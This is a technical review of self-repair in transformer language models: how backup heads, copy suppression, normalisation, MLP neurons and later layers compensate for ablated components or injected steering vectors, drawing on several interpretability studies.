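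In the task with Mary and John, the name movers write "Mary" into the stream, and the negative heads lower its logit, as they do for any predicted copy. When a researcher ablates the name movers, the stream contains a much weaker prediction of "Mary", so the negative heads attend to her name less and subtract less from its logit. If they go from subtracting 1 logit to subtracting 0.2, this counts as 0.8 logits of repair, although they have contributed nothing towards the right answer. If they only subtract less, this kind of repair cannot exceed what they subtracted in the intact model.

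McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much the direct effect of each later head rose. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 accounted for 39% of the total rise. This total covers only attention heads, so the two heads' share of all repair, including any by MLPs and normalisation, could be different. Much of the rest came from backup heads. Unlike 10.7 and 11.10, these attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it and more once the name movers are ablated, and they raise the logit of whatever they attend to.

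The trigger for the backup heads is less clear. McDougall and colleagues edited the name movers' output, as later heads receive it, to remove the direction that raises the correct name's logit. Most backup heads hardly responded, so they must depend on something else that the name movers write. In the Pythia models, a 2026 experiment removed the output of similar copying heads from the input to the backup heads alone. This didn't trigger the backup heads either, so the signal in those models probably reaches them through other components.

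Self-repair can also compensate for the loss of a component that makes the right answer less likely. If a researcher ablates head 10.7, the prediction it would have suppressed stays strong, and head 11.10 suppresses that prediction more.

Copy suppression is useful in the intact model, which helps explain why training would produce repair for damage that never occurs in normal use. Early layers copy too much, and the negative heads make the final prediction less overconfident. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 alone made GPT-2 Small underconfident on balance. McDougall and colleagues offer several theories of why such heads form, and none requires that surviving ablation benefit the model.

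### Repair on ordinary text

These studies used narrow sets of prompts, and a mechanism that matters for names in a template might hardly matter elsewhere. Rushing and Nanda therefore measured self-repair on The Pile, the large mixed collection of text on which the Pythia models were trained. They define it for a single attention head and the correct next token:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the token's logit after the ablation, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. If nothing downstream reacts, the two are equal and self-repair is zero. They used resample ablation, so ΔDE is roughly the original direct effect with its sign reversed. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, the formula gives:

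| Change in the logit | Self-repair | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Later components also got worse |
| −0.5 | 0 | No net reaction |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the model does better without the head |

Rushing and Nanda ablated every head in Pythia-1B, one at a time, on a million tokens, and averaged the results for each head. For many heads, the logit fell, but by less than the head's direct effect, so repair was partial. They found the same in GPT-2, other Pythia models and Llama-7B. Because any one head matters on few tokens, they also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect. Repair appeared mostly in the later layers. Ablating heads in early layers tended to do extra damage instead, because much of the later computation depends on what those heads write. They call this extra damage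 breakage.

The averages conceal enormous variation between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted four heads of Pythia-410M on 5,000 tokens each. Two were clearly repaired on average, yet on individual tokens the repair could be close to nothing or well above the head's direct effect. For head 20.14, the direct effect was often large but had no clear relationship with the change in the logit. No fixed percentage, such as "later layers restore 70%", describes these results, even for one head. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism. (Ahmad and colleagues dispute this on the basis of their graded ablations.)

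### Normalisation as repair

Some of the repaired heads in Pythia-1B are in the last layer, so no later layer can compensate for ablating them. The MLP in the same layer can't either, because Pythia runs it in parallel with the attention block and it doesn't receive the heads' output. The only step left before the unembedding is the final normalisation.

That step divides the stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length and falls to S′ if an ablation shortens the stream. For a head in the last layer, Rushing and Nanda derive

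Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

where "logit" is the correct token's logit before the ablation. Take a logit of 10, a head with a direct effect of 0.5, and a scale that falls by about 2%, so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.2 and the second subtracts 0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, which registers as 0.19 logits of self-repair, although no component has changed its output.

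Subtracting ΔDE from both sides gives the repair due to normalisation:

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1) · (logit + ΔDE)

The bracket is the logit that would remain without rescaling. The repair therefore depends on how strongly the rest of the model supports the answer, and only slightly on how much the head contributed. If the head's direct effect had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the same change of scale would have restored about 0.2, twice as much as the ablation removed. Normalisation alone can thus produce overshoot and a weak relationship between a head's direct effect and the damage from ablating it.

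An ablation usually shortens the residual stream because a component's output tends to point partly along the sum of the others. Removing that output makes the total shorter, and replacing it with one from an unrelated text is unlikely to restore the length. Rushing and Nanda checked this on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M, again on its top 2% of tokens. The normalisation scale fell on 91% of tokens after resample ablation, 99% after mean ablation and 100% after zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head's direct contribution to that logit had been positive. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation scale fixed while ablating.

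Rushing and Nanda estimate in their summary that normalisation accounts for around 30% of self-repair, but they calculated this figure by dividing the repair due to normalisation by the head's direct effect, not by the total repair. If all mechanisms together restored 60% of the direct effect, normalisation's 30% would be half of the repair. They also clipped each token's ratio to between 0% and 100% before averaging, because the raw ratios were too extreme to use. With this clipping, three tokens at 300% and seven at 0% would average 30% instead of 90%. Rushing and Nanda treat the number as a sign that the effect exists and is not trivial, not as a precise measurement.

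The much lower figure from Ahmad and colleagues, at most 4.5%, needn't contradict it. They measure the gap between the logits of competing answers, so rescaling changes their score only in proportion to that gap. With S/S′ at 1.02, a logit of 10 gains 0.2, but a lead of 4 gains only 0.08. How much repair researchers attribute to normalisation therefore depends partly on which metric they use.

### Neurons that stop subtracting

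Rushing and Nanda also examined the MLPs that McGrath and colleagues had found to erase earlier signals. Some neurons in these MLPs subtract part of what a head adds to a logit, and they subtract less when the head is ablated. Rushing and Nanda call this reduced subtraction anti-erasure.

They ablated a head just before the last MLP of Pythia-160M. For each of the tokens where that MLP repaired the most, they picked out the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. The MLP as a whole nearly always supported the correct token, so measuring only whole layers would not have revealed the erasure inside it.

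A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the most helpful neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens examined. The most helpful neurons vary by token. Among the tokens where the Pythia-160M head received the most repair, no neuron was in the top ten on more than 16% of them. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons suppress different groups of related words. This would explain some of the variation between prompts, because the amount of repair would depend on whether a neuron was suppressing the missing word.

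The few large changes occur alongside many small ones. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last MLP hardly change after an ablation, and that the other 40% change slightly in both directions, so their effects largely cancel. In Llama-7B, only the neuron that contributed most to self-repair was, on average, an erasure neuron. Anti-erasure is therefore only part of how MLPs respond to an ablation.

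### Why training would produce backups

Normalisation, copy suppression and anti-erasure all produce repair as a side effect of what the intact model already does. A backup head that starts copying "Mary" is harder to explain this way. McGrath and colleagues speculate that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, occasionally breaks a component during training, and that a model with spare components would lose less when this happens.

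Rushing and Nanda prefer a hypothesis they call iterative inference, in which each layer improves the draft prediction in the residual stream where it can. Several heads at different depths can move a name, and they respond to a shared signal that a name is needed. The first of these heads moves the name and writes something that marks the task as done. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal stays in the stream and a later head responds to it.

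Some evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names even with the name movers intact. The backup heads also move names in some ordinary text. And when Rushing and Nanda tripled the output of a head in GPT-2 Medium and added it to the head's own input, the head's direct effect fell, as it should if heads do less when that output is already in the stream.

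However, Rushing and Nanda have the impression that there is little self-repair for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. Some tasks may also need several heads working in a fixed order, which leaves no obvious place for a later head to compensate. If iterative inference is right, it applies to only some of a model's tasks.

### Different models, different routes

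Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to indirect object identification with an accounting that leaves almost nothing over. They ablated the heads that copy the right name and wrote the harm to the output as

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct effect that the ablation removes. R is release, the amount by which copy suppression weakens. B is the net change in all the other heads and MLPs, and N is the contribution of the final normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Release accounted for 0.32, the other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14.

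They then compared six Pythia models, trained on the same data in the same order, after ablations that each removed roughly 0.8 logits of direct effect. The table shows the share of that effect that each route restored, calculated from their measurements on 2,000 prompts.

| Pythia model | Release of copy suppression | Other heads and MLPs | Normalisation | All repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 73% | 20% | 15% | 108% |
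| 1B | −6% | 128% | 6% | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0% | 99% | 4% | 104% |
| 2.8B | 19% | 20% | 7% | 46% |
| 6.9B | 13% | 18% | 1% | 32% |
| 12B | 9% | 17% | 6% | 32% |

The three smaller models restored more than they had lost, and the two largest restored less than a third of their loss. Even models that repaired about equally well did so in different ways. The 410M model's repair came mostly from the release of suppression by its negative heads, while none of the 1.4B model's repair did. The 410M model had more suppression to release than the 12B model, because its negative heads were subtracting about a quarter of the intact logit difference, compared with about a twentieth in the 12B model.

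In the 1B model, a single head supplied at least 90% of the helpful response from attention. Gupta and colleagues reran the ablation while holding that head at its usual output, and the model still performed slightly better than the intact model. When they held the copy suppression heads at their usual output as well, the full loss reached the logits. The backup head probably copies the name back into the stream normally, which keeps the copy suppression heads subtracting it, and they stop subtracting when that copy is missing. So a route that appears to do nothing in the table can compensate when another one fails.

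The larger models' heads may still react to an ablation even though their net repair is weak. In the 12B model, the remaining heads together restored only 0.07 logits, but when Gupta and colleagues prevented 34 of them from adjusting, the harm rose by 0.30. Perhaps the helpful adjustments are spread over many heads and partly cancelled by harmful ones.

It is too early to conclude that repair fades as models grow, because Gupta and colleagues tested one trained model of each size, used one family of sentences, and ablated by setting outputs to zero. A second family of models, Meta's OPT, supports the trend. When Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of its copying heads to 4 bits, the share of the lost direct effect that reached the output rose from 41% in the smallest model to 98% in the largest. The rounding experiments also show that repair can occur when heads are damaged but still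 running. In Pythia-410M, coarsely rounding ten heads reduced their direct effect by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

### What an explanation has to fit

Overshoot is hard to explain if later layers pull the stream back to where it would have been. Such a pull should weaken as the stream approaches its usual path, so it should not leave the 1B model 0.23 logits better than before the ablation. Overshoot is easier to explain if several mechanisms respond separately and none of them depends on the size of the remaining loss. Normalisation scales up whatever is left in the stream, and a backup head's own weights determine how strongly it copies.

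Partial repair is less informative because either mechanism could produce it. A counterweight can restore only what it was removing, and a pull could leave the repair incomplete if it has only a few layers left to act. The variation between tokens is also weaker evidence against a pull than it might seem. A direct effect measures a head's output along one direction, so two ablations with the same direct effect can move the stream by very different distances. A fair test would compare ablations that move the stream by the same distance.

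The same limitation makes it risky to infer from a recovered answer that the stream has recovered too. Suppose a head writes a vector of length 10, of which 3 units point in the direction that raises the correct logit. If later components restore only those 3 units, the answer's score recovers completely, but the stream is still about 9.5 units from where it would have been. When normalisation causes the repair, none of the missing vector is restored. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the attention layer that takes over also replaces the other information the ablated layer would have supplied. Garg and Beck (2026) give the same warning in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* about models that answer correctly from damaged prompts, since matching answers don't establish that the underlying computation was preserved.

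## Is self-repair a general pull back to normal, or specific wiring?

An ordinary ablation compares a model with and without a component. If a later component contributes more after the ablation, it may have switched on when its usual input vanished, or its output may always have varied in proportion to that input. Two measurements aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, so Ahmad and colleagues weakened a signal in steps and measured the response at each step.

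### An ablation as a dose

Four instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, judged whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. The score was the gap between the average logits of words like "true" and words like "false" at the first token of the answer, counted as positive when the model was right. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for much of this gap. Setting these core neurons to the values they take on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the gap.

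The dose λ measures how much of the difference between the two statements a core neuron still carries. If a is its activation on the statement and a′ its activation on the partner, a dose of λ sets it to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2

For example, a neuron might have an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. When the input is the true statement, the activation stays at 6 at λ = 1. At λ = 0 it is 4, which carries no information about which statement is in the input. At λ = −1 it is 2, so the neuron's signal is inverted.

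Zero ablation sets this neuron to 0, which is a dose of −2. That pushes it further towards "false" than the false statement does, although researchers would normally describe the experiment as removing the neuron's signal. Mean ablation gives a dose near λ = 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 on pairs where the two activations hardly differ, and the furthest was 5.1. In GPT-2 Small, mean ablation of name mover 9.6 gave 40% of sentence pairs a dose outside the range from −1 to 1, compared with 8% for name mover 9.9. With resampling, each text's dose depends on which replacement the researcher draws. Some of the large variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found may therefore be variation in the dose, though Ahmad and colleagues have not tested this on ordinary text.

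They measured what a later component does at a given dose by replacing its activation with the one it has on the partner statement at the matching dose, and recording how far the score fell. This fall is the component's contribution, E(λ), which is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. They then fitted the straight line introduced earlier, E(λ) = own + γλ.

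### One neuron from clean to inverted

Neuron 8773 in the last layer of Mistral-7B writes in a direction that promotes words like "false". For true statements, the fitted line has own ≈ −0.40 and γ ≈ −0.40.

| Dose λ | State of the core neurons | Contribution on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unchanged | −0.40 − 0.40 = −0.80 |
| 0.5 | Half the signal left | −0.40 − 0.20 = −0.60 |
| 0 | No signal left | −0.40 |
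| −0.5 | Half inverted | −0.40 + 0.20 = −0.20 |
| −1 | Fully inverted | −0.40 + 0.40 = 0 |

The neuron lowered the score in the intact model, and lowered it less as the signal from the core neurons weakened. Its measured contribution rose from −0.77 to 0.02, so a researcher who compared only λ = 1 with λ = 0 might mistake it for a backup.

Ahmad and colleagues repeated this for 81 directions that later neurons and attention heads write. They had chosen the directions from the weights alone, before applying any dose, because each promotes or suppresses words for truth or falsity. The slope differed reliably from zero for 68 of them. It was negative for 52, which they call counterweights, and positive for 16, which they call relays because these pass the signal on. A different selection method could have given a very different ratio of counterweights to relays.

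They fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then measured the responses at 0.5 and −0.5. The lines predicted these new measurements with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

The weights also partly predict how strongly a later component responds. The component's slope tends to be steeper when the direction a core neuron writes more closely matches the directions the component reads, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. The match doesn't predict whether the slope is positive or negative. It also correlates about as well with the component's effect in the intact model as with the slope, so it may measure general influence rather than repair in particular. The same components respond in the base models, before instruction tuning, so pretraining is enough to produce them.

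The 4.5% limit on normalisation's share comes from three of the four models. In every model, large enough doses turned a neuron's contribution from negative to positive, which rescaling can't do. But the limit applies only to swaps, which don't necessarily shorten the stream, and Ahmad and colleagues say it doesn't carry over to deletion.

### How much the straight line proves

If a component switches on after damage, its response should stay flat until the signal falls below some level and then rise. The measured responses instead change steadily from the first reduction in dose. This is evidence against a switch, but weaker evidence than the R² values suggest.

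At the held-out doses, a slightly bent curve had about a sixth of the squared error of a straight line. The bend barely changed the slopes, so the line remains a good summary. A bigger worry is that each measurement averages about 500 pairs of statements. If a component switched on at a different dose for each statement, the average could still rise smoothly. Curves for individual statements would be a better test. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that their results don't rule out a component that is inactive in the intact model and starts working only after an ablation.

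The line holds only between λ = 1 and λ = −1. At λ = −7 it predicts a contribution of about 2.4 for the Mistral neuron, but the measured value was 1.4, slightly lower than at λ = −5. The experiments on the four larger models also cover only one task, with the answer read from a single token. Even on that task, the strength of the response varies widely between models. Inverting the core neurons lowered the average score by about 5 logits in Qwen and 2 in Llama. The contribution of the strongest counterweight rose by about 2.4 in Qwen but only 0.07 in Llama.

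A negative slope also covers two kinds of behaviour that McGrath and colleagues separated: opposing the right answer less and supporting it more. One direction written by an attention head in layer 22 of Mistral has own ≈ 0.30 and γ ≈ −0.08, so it supports the right answer by about 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.30 once the signal from the core is gone. Ahmad and colleagues count it among the counterweights, but it behaves like a backup because it already supported the right answer in the intact model.

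This matters for their test on GPT-2 Small, where they swapped the signals of name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Of the known circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, the copy suppression head, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. Five of the other six are backup name movers, with slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup is the release of a coupling that was already active. Their data support a coupling that exists before the ablation, but a backup head's slope alone doesn't establish that the coupling was holding back the right name.

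The clear exception was head 11.10, the other copy suppression head, whose response fell and then rose as the dose changed. When Ahmad and colleagues also fixed head 10.7 at its swapped value, head 11.10's response became linear, because most of the name movers' influence on it had been passing through head 10.7. A simple response can therefore look complicated when another component lies between the damaged heads and the one that responds.

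### Negative feedback along one direction

A counterweight is compatible with contraction. Suppose the residual stream has coordinate s along some direction, and a later neuron writes −0.3s along it. If a researcher adds 2 to s, the neuron's output changes by −0.6, leaving a disturbance of 1.4.

The same neuron shrinks ordinary information just as much. If true statements have s = 5 and false ones have s = −5, the neuron moves them to 3.5 and −3.5, also reducing the distance between them by 30%. The neuron's output depends on the value of s, not how it arose, so the neuron can't treat disturbances differently.

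In the dose experiments, each core neuron at λ = −1 has a normal activation, taken from a real statement. If abnormal values triggered the repair, the response should be weak there, but it is larger than anywhere else between 1 and −1. It levels off once the dose moves well beyond natural values. The attractor proposal could still hold if the stream as a whole is abnormal at λ = −1, because the core neurons signal "false" while the rest of the stream comes from a true statement. The pull would then have to respond to inconsistency between parts of the stream and grow in nearly exact proportion to the swapped signal. A fixed connection explains this proportionality with fewer assumptions.

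How far the stream itself returned remains unknown, because Ahmad and colleagues measured only contributions to the logits.

### The right heads and the wrong heads

If any sufficiently large disturbance set off the same repair, it shouldn't matter which heads a researcher removes. Gong and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 Small with a method they call conditional co-ablation. They ablate each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of other heads, and score the candidate by how much its effect grows:

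score = effect after removing the set − effect in the intact model

If removing a head has an effect of 0.1 in the intact model and 0.6 after the set is removed, the head scores 0.5. A head with an effect of 0.8 both times scores 0, even though removing it has a larger effect. The method measures effects by the change in the whole next-token distribution, so it doesn't require specifying the right answer.

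With the three name movers removed, conditional co-ablation ranked the eight known backups near the top of the 141 remaining heads. Its AUC, the chance that a random backup ranks above a random other head, was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUC to 0.983, so rescaling had been obscuring the backups rather than creating them.

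For the comparison, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in how much removing them hurt the task and in how far it shifted the output distribution. Removing these sets revealed the backups with an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The eight backups therefore respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

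This rules out a single repair mechanism that responds to all damage. It is weaker evidence against a general pull produced by many components. Removing different heads moves the residual stream in different directions, so a general pull would need a different correction each time and might involve different components. Gong and colleagues also matched the sets by their effects on the output, so removing them may not have moved the stream equally far. The experiment would have been a better test of a general pull if it had also measured how much of the damage from the wrong sets the model repaired.

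Gong and colleagues' other results fit a graded response. The backups' influence grew as they removed one, two and then all three name movers. Gong and colleagues call the backups "dormant", but that overstates how inactive they were, since together they contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model and 1.68 after all three name movers were gone. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs, the model's lead for the right name fell by a further 0.57, so the backups had been compensating for the loss by adding support for that name.

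Outside this circuit, the evidence is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their scores with directly measured repair in twelve other cases, covering four kinds of mechanism in the same model. The scores and the measurements agreed in direction in eleven cases, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12. Most of the repair in those cases can't be traced as clearly to specific wiring.

### When the damage is in the text

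Some recoveries depend more on redundant information in the input than on backup components. Garg and Beck trained small attention-only transformers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They trained the models only on clean sequences, then tested them on new ones in which 10% to 90% of the numbers were corrupted, for example by being replaced with zeros. Their ten-layer model still predicted the next number correctly about half the time when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

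To trace the recovery, they ran the corrupted sequence and copied in activations from the clean run, one group of positions at a time. At the first layer, restoring a corrupted position changed the correct answer's logit about 20 times as much as restoring an uncorrupted one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring the uncorrupted positions had the larger effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from restoring the position that makes the prediction. Garg and Beck found a similar shift in five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters when they corrupted words in reading and reasoning questions.

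Recomputation explains this pattern well. A sequence with a constant step repeats the same rule many times, so a model can work out the rule from the uncorrupted numbers. No single layer's attention heads were essential either. When Garg and Beck replaced the attention patterns of up to all eight heads in one layer with plain averaging, accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged over the choice of layer, changed little.

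If self-repair worked through an attractor, successful runs would leave the clean path and then return to it. At the predicting position of the ten-layer model, they instead stayed close to it, with a cosine similarity to the clean run of around 0.95 through all the layers. The failed runs fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. Similarity started high partly because the predicting position was never corrupted directly, so the damage could reach it only through attention. This looks more like preventing an error from reaching that position than correcting it afterward.

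One finding does resemble a basin with an edge. Garg and Beck moved the clean stream towards the corrupted one in steps and compared the change in the correct logit with a linear prediction. Failed runs departed from the prediction about twice as much as successful runs at a quarter of the distance, and about four times as much at the full distance. They attribute this to stronger curvature in the failed cases. But the failed streams may simply have moved further, which could produce the same widening gap even if the curvature were the same.

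In the pretrained models, closeness to the clean run often predicted success poorly. On science and common-sense questions, the streams for right and wrong answers frequently stayed about equally close to it in angle. If models recovered by returning to their usual path, the two should have separated more clearly. Garg and Beck treat recovery from bad input as a different problem from recovery after an ablation. The difference matters here because deleting a head leaves the prompt intact, so the model has more to recompute from than when the prompt is damaged.

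### Models that run the same layers again

Looped transformers pass the residual stream through the same layers several times, so the word "attractor" can apply to them more literally than to ordinary transformers. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) studies two of them. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 repeats a four-layer block, 16 times in these experiments, and feeds the encoded prompt back in at every repeat.

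They located concepts with the Jacobian lens, which averages the Jacobian from one layer to a later one over many texts. For any word, the averaged Jacobian gives the direction in the earlier stream that most raises the word's score later on. To ablate a concept, they removed the stream's component along its direction. In a broader version, they removed the ten word directions that together best reconstructed the stream at that point. The table shows how many previously correct answers stayed correct after ablation.

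| Model | What they removed | Where | Answers still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | One concept direction | Loops 2 to 4 | 71% |
| Ouro | One concept direction | Loop 2 only | 42 of 42 |
| Ouro | Ten directions | Loop 2 only | 6 of 42 |
| Huginn | Ten directions | Several repeats before the end | 27 of 28 |
| Huginn | Ten directions | Last repeats | 0 of 28 |

Removing ten directions for randomly chosen words left 87% to 97% of answers intact, so the damage does not come from the number of directions removed.

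Ouro can lose one concept in the second loop without any visible effect on its answers. In a related experiment, Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another, such as one country with another, in the second loop only. In the trials where the original answer survived, the answer implied by the new concept typically ranked 7th at the end of the second loop and 44th by the end of the fourth, while the original answer returned to first. Replacing the concept in every remaining loop changed the answer in 38% of trials, compared with 21% for the second loop alone.

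Wang and Reid conclude that later loops derive the concept again from the prompt. That is plausible, but a basin would also explain why removing one direction and removing ten had different results, because it should undo a small displacement but not a large one. The ten directions were chosen to reconstruct as much of the stream as possible, so removing them presumably moved it much further than removing one. To decide between the two explanations in Ouro, researchers would have to damage the prompt's activations as well and see whether the recovery stops.

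Wang and Reid come close to this test in Huginn, because they can change the prompt it receives partway through its repeats. Weakening the repeated input to a quarter of its strength or less changed the next token on all eight test prompts, even when they weakened it for only the last four of the 16 repeats. They also switched the input to that of a prompt that differed from the original by one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 trials, including those where they switched after three quarters of the repeats. The old answer faded within about two repeats, so nothing in the stream was holding it in place.

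This seems to favour recomputation over attraction, but in a model of this kind the two can be the same process. Consider a single number x that a loop updates by the rule

x → 0.3x + input

With an input of 7, x settles at 10. If x is moved to 20, it returns towards 10 through 13, 10.9 and 10.27. If the input changes to 14, x leaves 10 and settles at 20. The rule is a contraction, and 10 is an attractor only while the input is 7. Huginn recovers from a broad ablation made several repeats before the end and switches quickly to a new prompt, as one would expect from a map like this. Wang and Reid did not check whether different starting states converge under the same input, so contraction in Huginn remains a reasonable guess.

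An ordinary transformer has no such repeated input. A similar return is possible, but it would depend on what the attention heads read from the rest of the prompt and on whether those activations are undamaged.

### How much room is left for a general pull

In the best-studied cases, specific mechanisms account for most of the self-repair and leave little for a general restoring force to explain. The name movers' backups respond to particular heads, the counterweights respond to particular signals in proportion to their strength, and recovery from corrupted text uses information that survived elsewhere. Each mechanism has limits that a shared pull towards normal would not obviously have. It is also unclear why such a pull would respond so differently to two equally damaging ablations.

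The strongest argument for a general pull is that specific wiring could add up to one. If a model had counterweights for most directions in its stream, their combined effect would be a contraction, and the two accounts would differ only in how many directions are covered. Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions, but all of them concern truth and falsity, so the results don't show how complete the coverage is. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found damping of random directions, which suggests a weak background effect, but hardly a selective one.

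A direct test would apply disturbances of equal length, some from ablating different components and some random, and measure the absolute distance from the undisturbed run at every later layer. It would then repeat these measurements with the relevant parts of the prompt also corrupted. None of these four studies ran that test, so a modest general pull could still exist alongside the specific mechanisms, but the repair they measured doesn't require one.

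## What do later layers do to a vector added to the stream?

Backup heads, which can replace a missing signal, can't remove a steering vector. To cancel it, some later layer has to write the opposite vector. Layers routinely write in opposing directions, even when nobody interferes with the model. Patrawala and colleagues recorded every layer's contribution on about 100,000 tokens of text and calculated the cosine similarity between each pair of layers' contributions. In five of the seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4. For layers further apart, it was mostly around zero or above. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this opposition.

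A cosine of −0.2 means that most of what the second layer writes is perpendicular to what the first layer wrote. If both contributions have length 10, the second removes 2 units of what the first added and writes about 9.8 units in other directions. Chance still doesn't explain the negative cosine, because when Patrawala and colleagues paired contributions from different tokens, the cosine averaged −0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.033.

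The opposition develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through and had appeared in the middle layers by 21%. It is strongest in the first two-thirds of a model's layers and comes mostly from the MLPs. It also depends on the token. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 12 pairs of neighbouring layers noticeably opposed each other on a line break, but fewer than 8 did on the word "sustainability". Every extra 1,000 tokens of context added about one more pair. Patrawala and colleagues infer that the cancellation helps a model process tokens whose meaning depends on what came before.

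They also considered whether a block writes too much because it can't detect the length of the stream, and the next layer then removes the excess. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because the opposition remains strong in Gemma 2, which normalises each block's output as well as its input, and in OLMo 2, which normalises the output instead of the input.

### Scaling one layer's contribution

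Two layers could oppose each other without interacting, if both respond to the same earlier content in opposite ways. Patrawala and colleagues therefore changed the size of one layer's contribution and watched the next layer. With x for the stream before the first layer and a for that layer's contribution, they gave the next layer

x + (1 + α)a

and varied α from −1, which deletes the contribution, to 1, which doubles it. The larger the contribution, the more the next layer's output pointed against it, and the cosine changed almost in a straight line. When they deleted the contribution, the cosine became positive, most strongly in early layers. The next layer was then writing some of the missing content itself.

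This resembles the fixed counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues measured. A component with a positive "own" term and a negative slope γ supports a signal when it is absent and opposes it when it is at full strength, without any error detection.

The correction weakens when the contribution becomes very large. The paper's main text gives the threshold as twice the normal size, but its appendix gives it as α = 2, which is three times the normal size. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering may need to exceed what the next layer can correct, and that this may be why an earlier study had to amplify features to as much as ten times their highest natural value. But they didn't test steering vectors, which may not resemble anything the previous layer would write.

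### Some directions reversed, others reinforced

The matrix R, which gives a layer's response to small changes in its input, shows which parts of a contribution the next layer opposes. Patrawala and colleagues used its symmetric part, (R + Rᵀ)/2. If u is an eigenvector of this matrix with length 1 and eigenvalue λ, then

uᵀRu = λ

so λ is the amount that the layer writes along u for each unit of disturbance along u. At λ = −1, the layer cancels the disturbance in that direction completely. At 0 it leaves the disturbance alone, and at 0.5 it adds half as much again. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative.

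They then looked at the 50 eigenvectors that carried the largest shares of the previous layer's contribution. Across 50 cases in which the layers opposed each other, the eigenvalues formed two clusters, one near −1 and one near 0.5. In 50 cases without opposition, the eigenvalues had a single peak at 0. So a layer appears to erase some parts of what the previous layer wrote and strengthen others.

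Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer writes several candidate features and the next layer, which has more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the ones that don't fit. They describe this as a conceptual framework and didn't test it.

The two clusters cover only part of the contribution, because the 50 directions account for little more than 15% of its squared length. The eigenvalues also measure only what a layer writes along the disturbance's direction, so even a layer with λ = −1 could rotate the disturbance without shrinking it.

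These results are compatible with Dam and Gopalakrishnan's finding that a layer damps its predecessor's output only slightly more than it damps a random vector, because strong effects in opposite directions can produce a modest average. For example, equal parts of −1 and 0.5 average −0.25.

A steering vector added just after a layer reaches the next layer in the same way as that layer's own contribution. The next layer could therefore cancel most of a vector that lies along the reversed directions, and should amplify one that lies along the reinforced directions. A general pull back to normal wouldn't be expected to reinforce any direction. Patrawala and colleagues suggest steering along directions that the next layer doesn't correct, which would test whether this cancellation causes steering resistance.

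### Does an injected vector decay?

*Detecting the Disturbance* followed injected vectors over many layers, though it mainly tested whether Llama 3.1 8B Instruct can report on changes to its own activations. The researchers built vectors for concepts such as dust and betrayal, added one to the tokens of a single sentence out of ten, and asked the model to identify that sentence. The model was right up to 88% of the time after injections at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing, but did no better than chance after injections at layer 11 or later.

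To find out why, they ran the same text with and without the injection. At each layer they calculated the cosine between the two streams and the projection of their difference onto the injected vector v:

p = (x_injected − x) · v / |v|

The cosine returned towards 1 in later layers, and p fell roughly exponentially.

Dilution could explain the cosine but not the fall in p, because p uses the raw difference and doesn't divide by the length of the stream. If later layers didn't react to the vector, p would stay at its starting value. The layers after the injection must therefore have written in the opposite direction to the vector, so the fall in p is better evidence of active removal than the cosine is.

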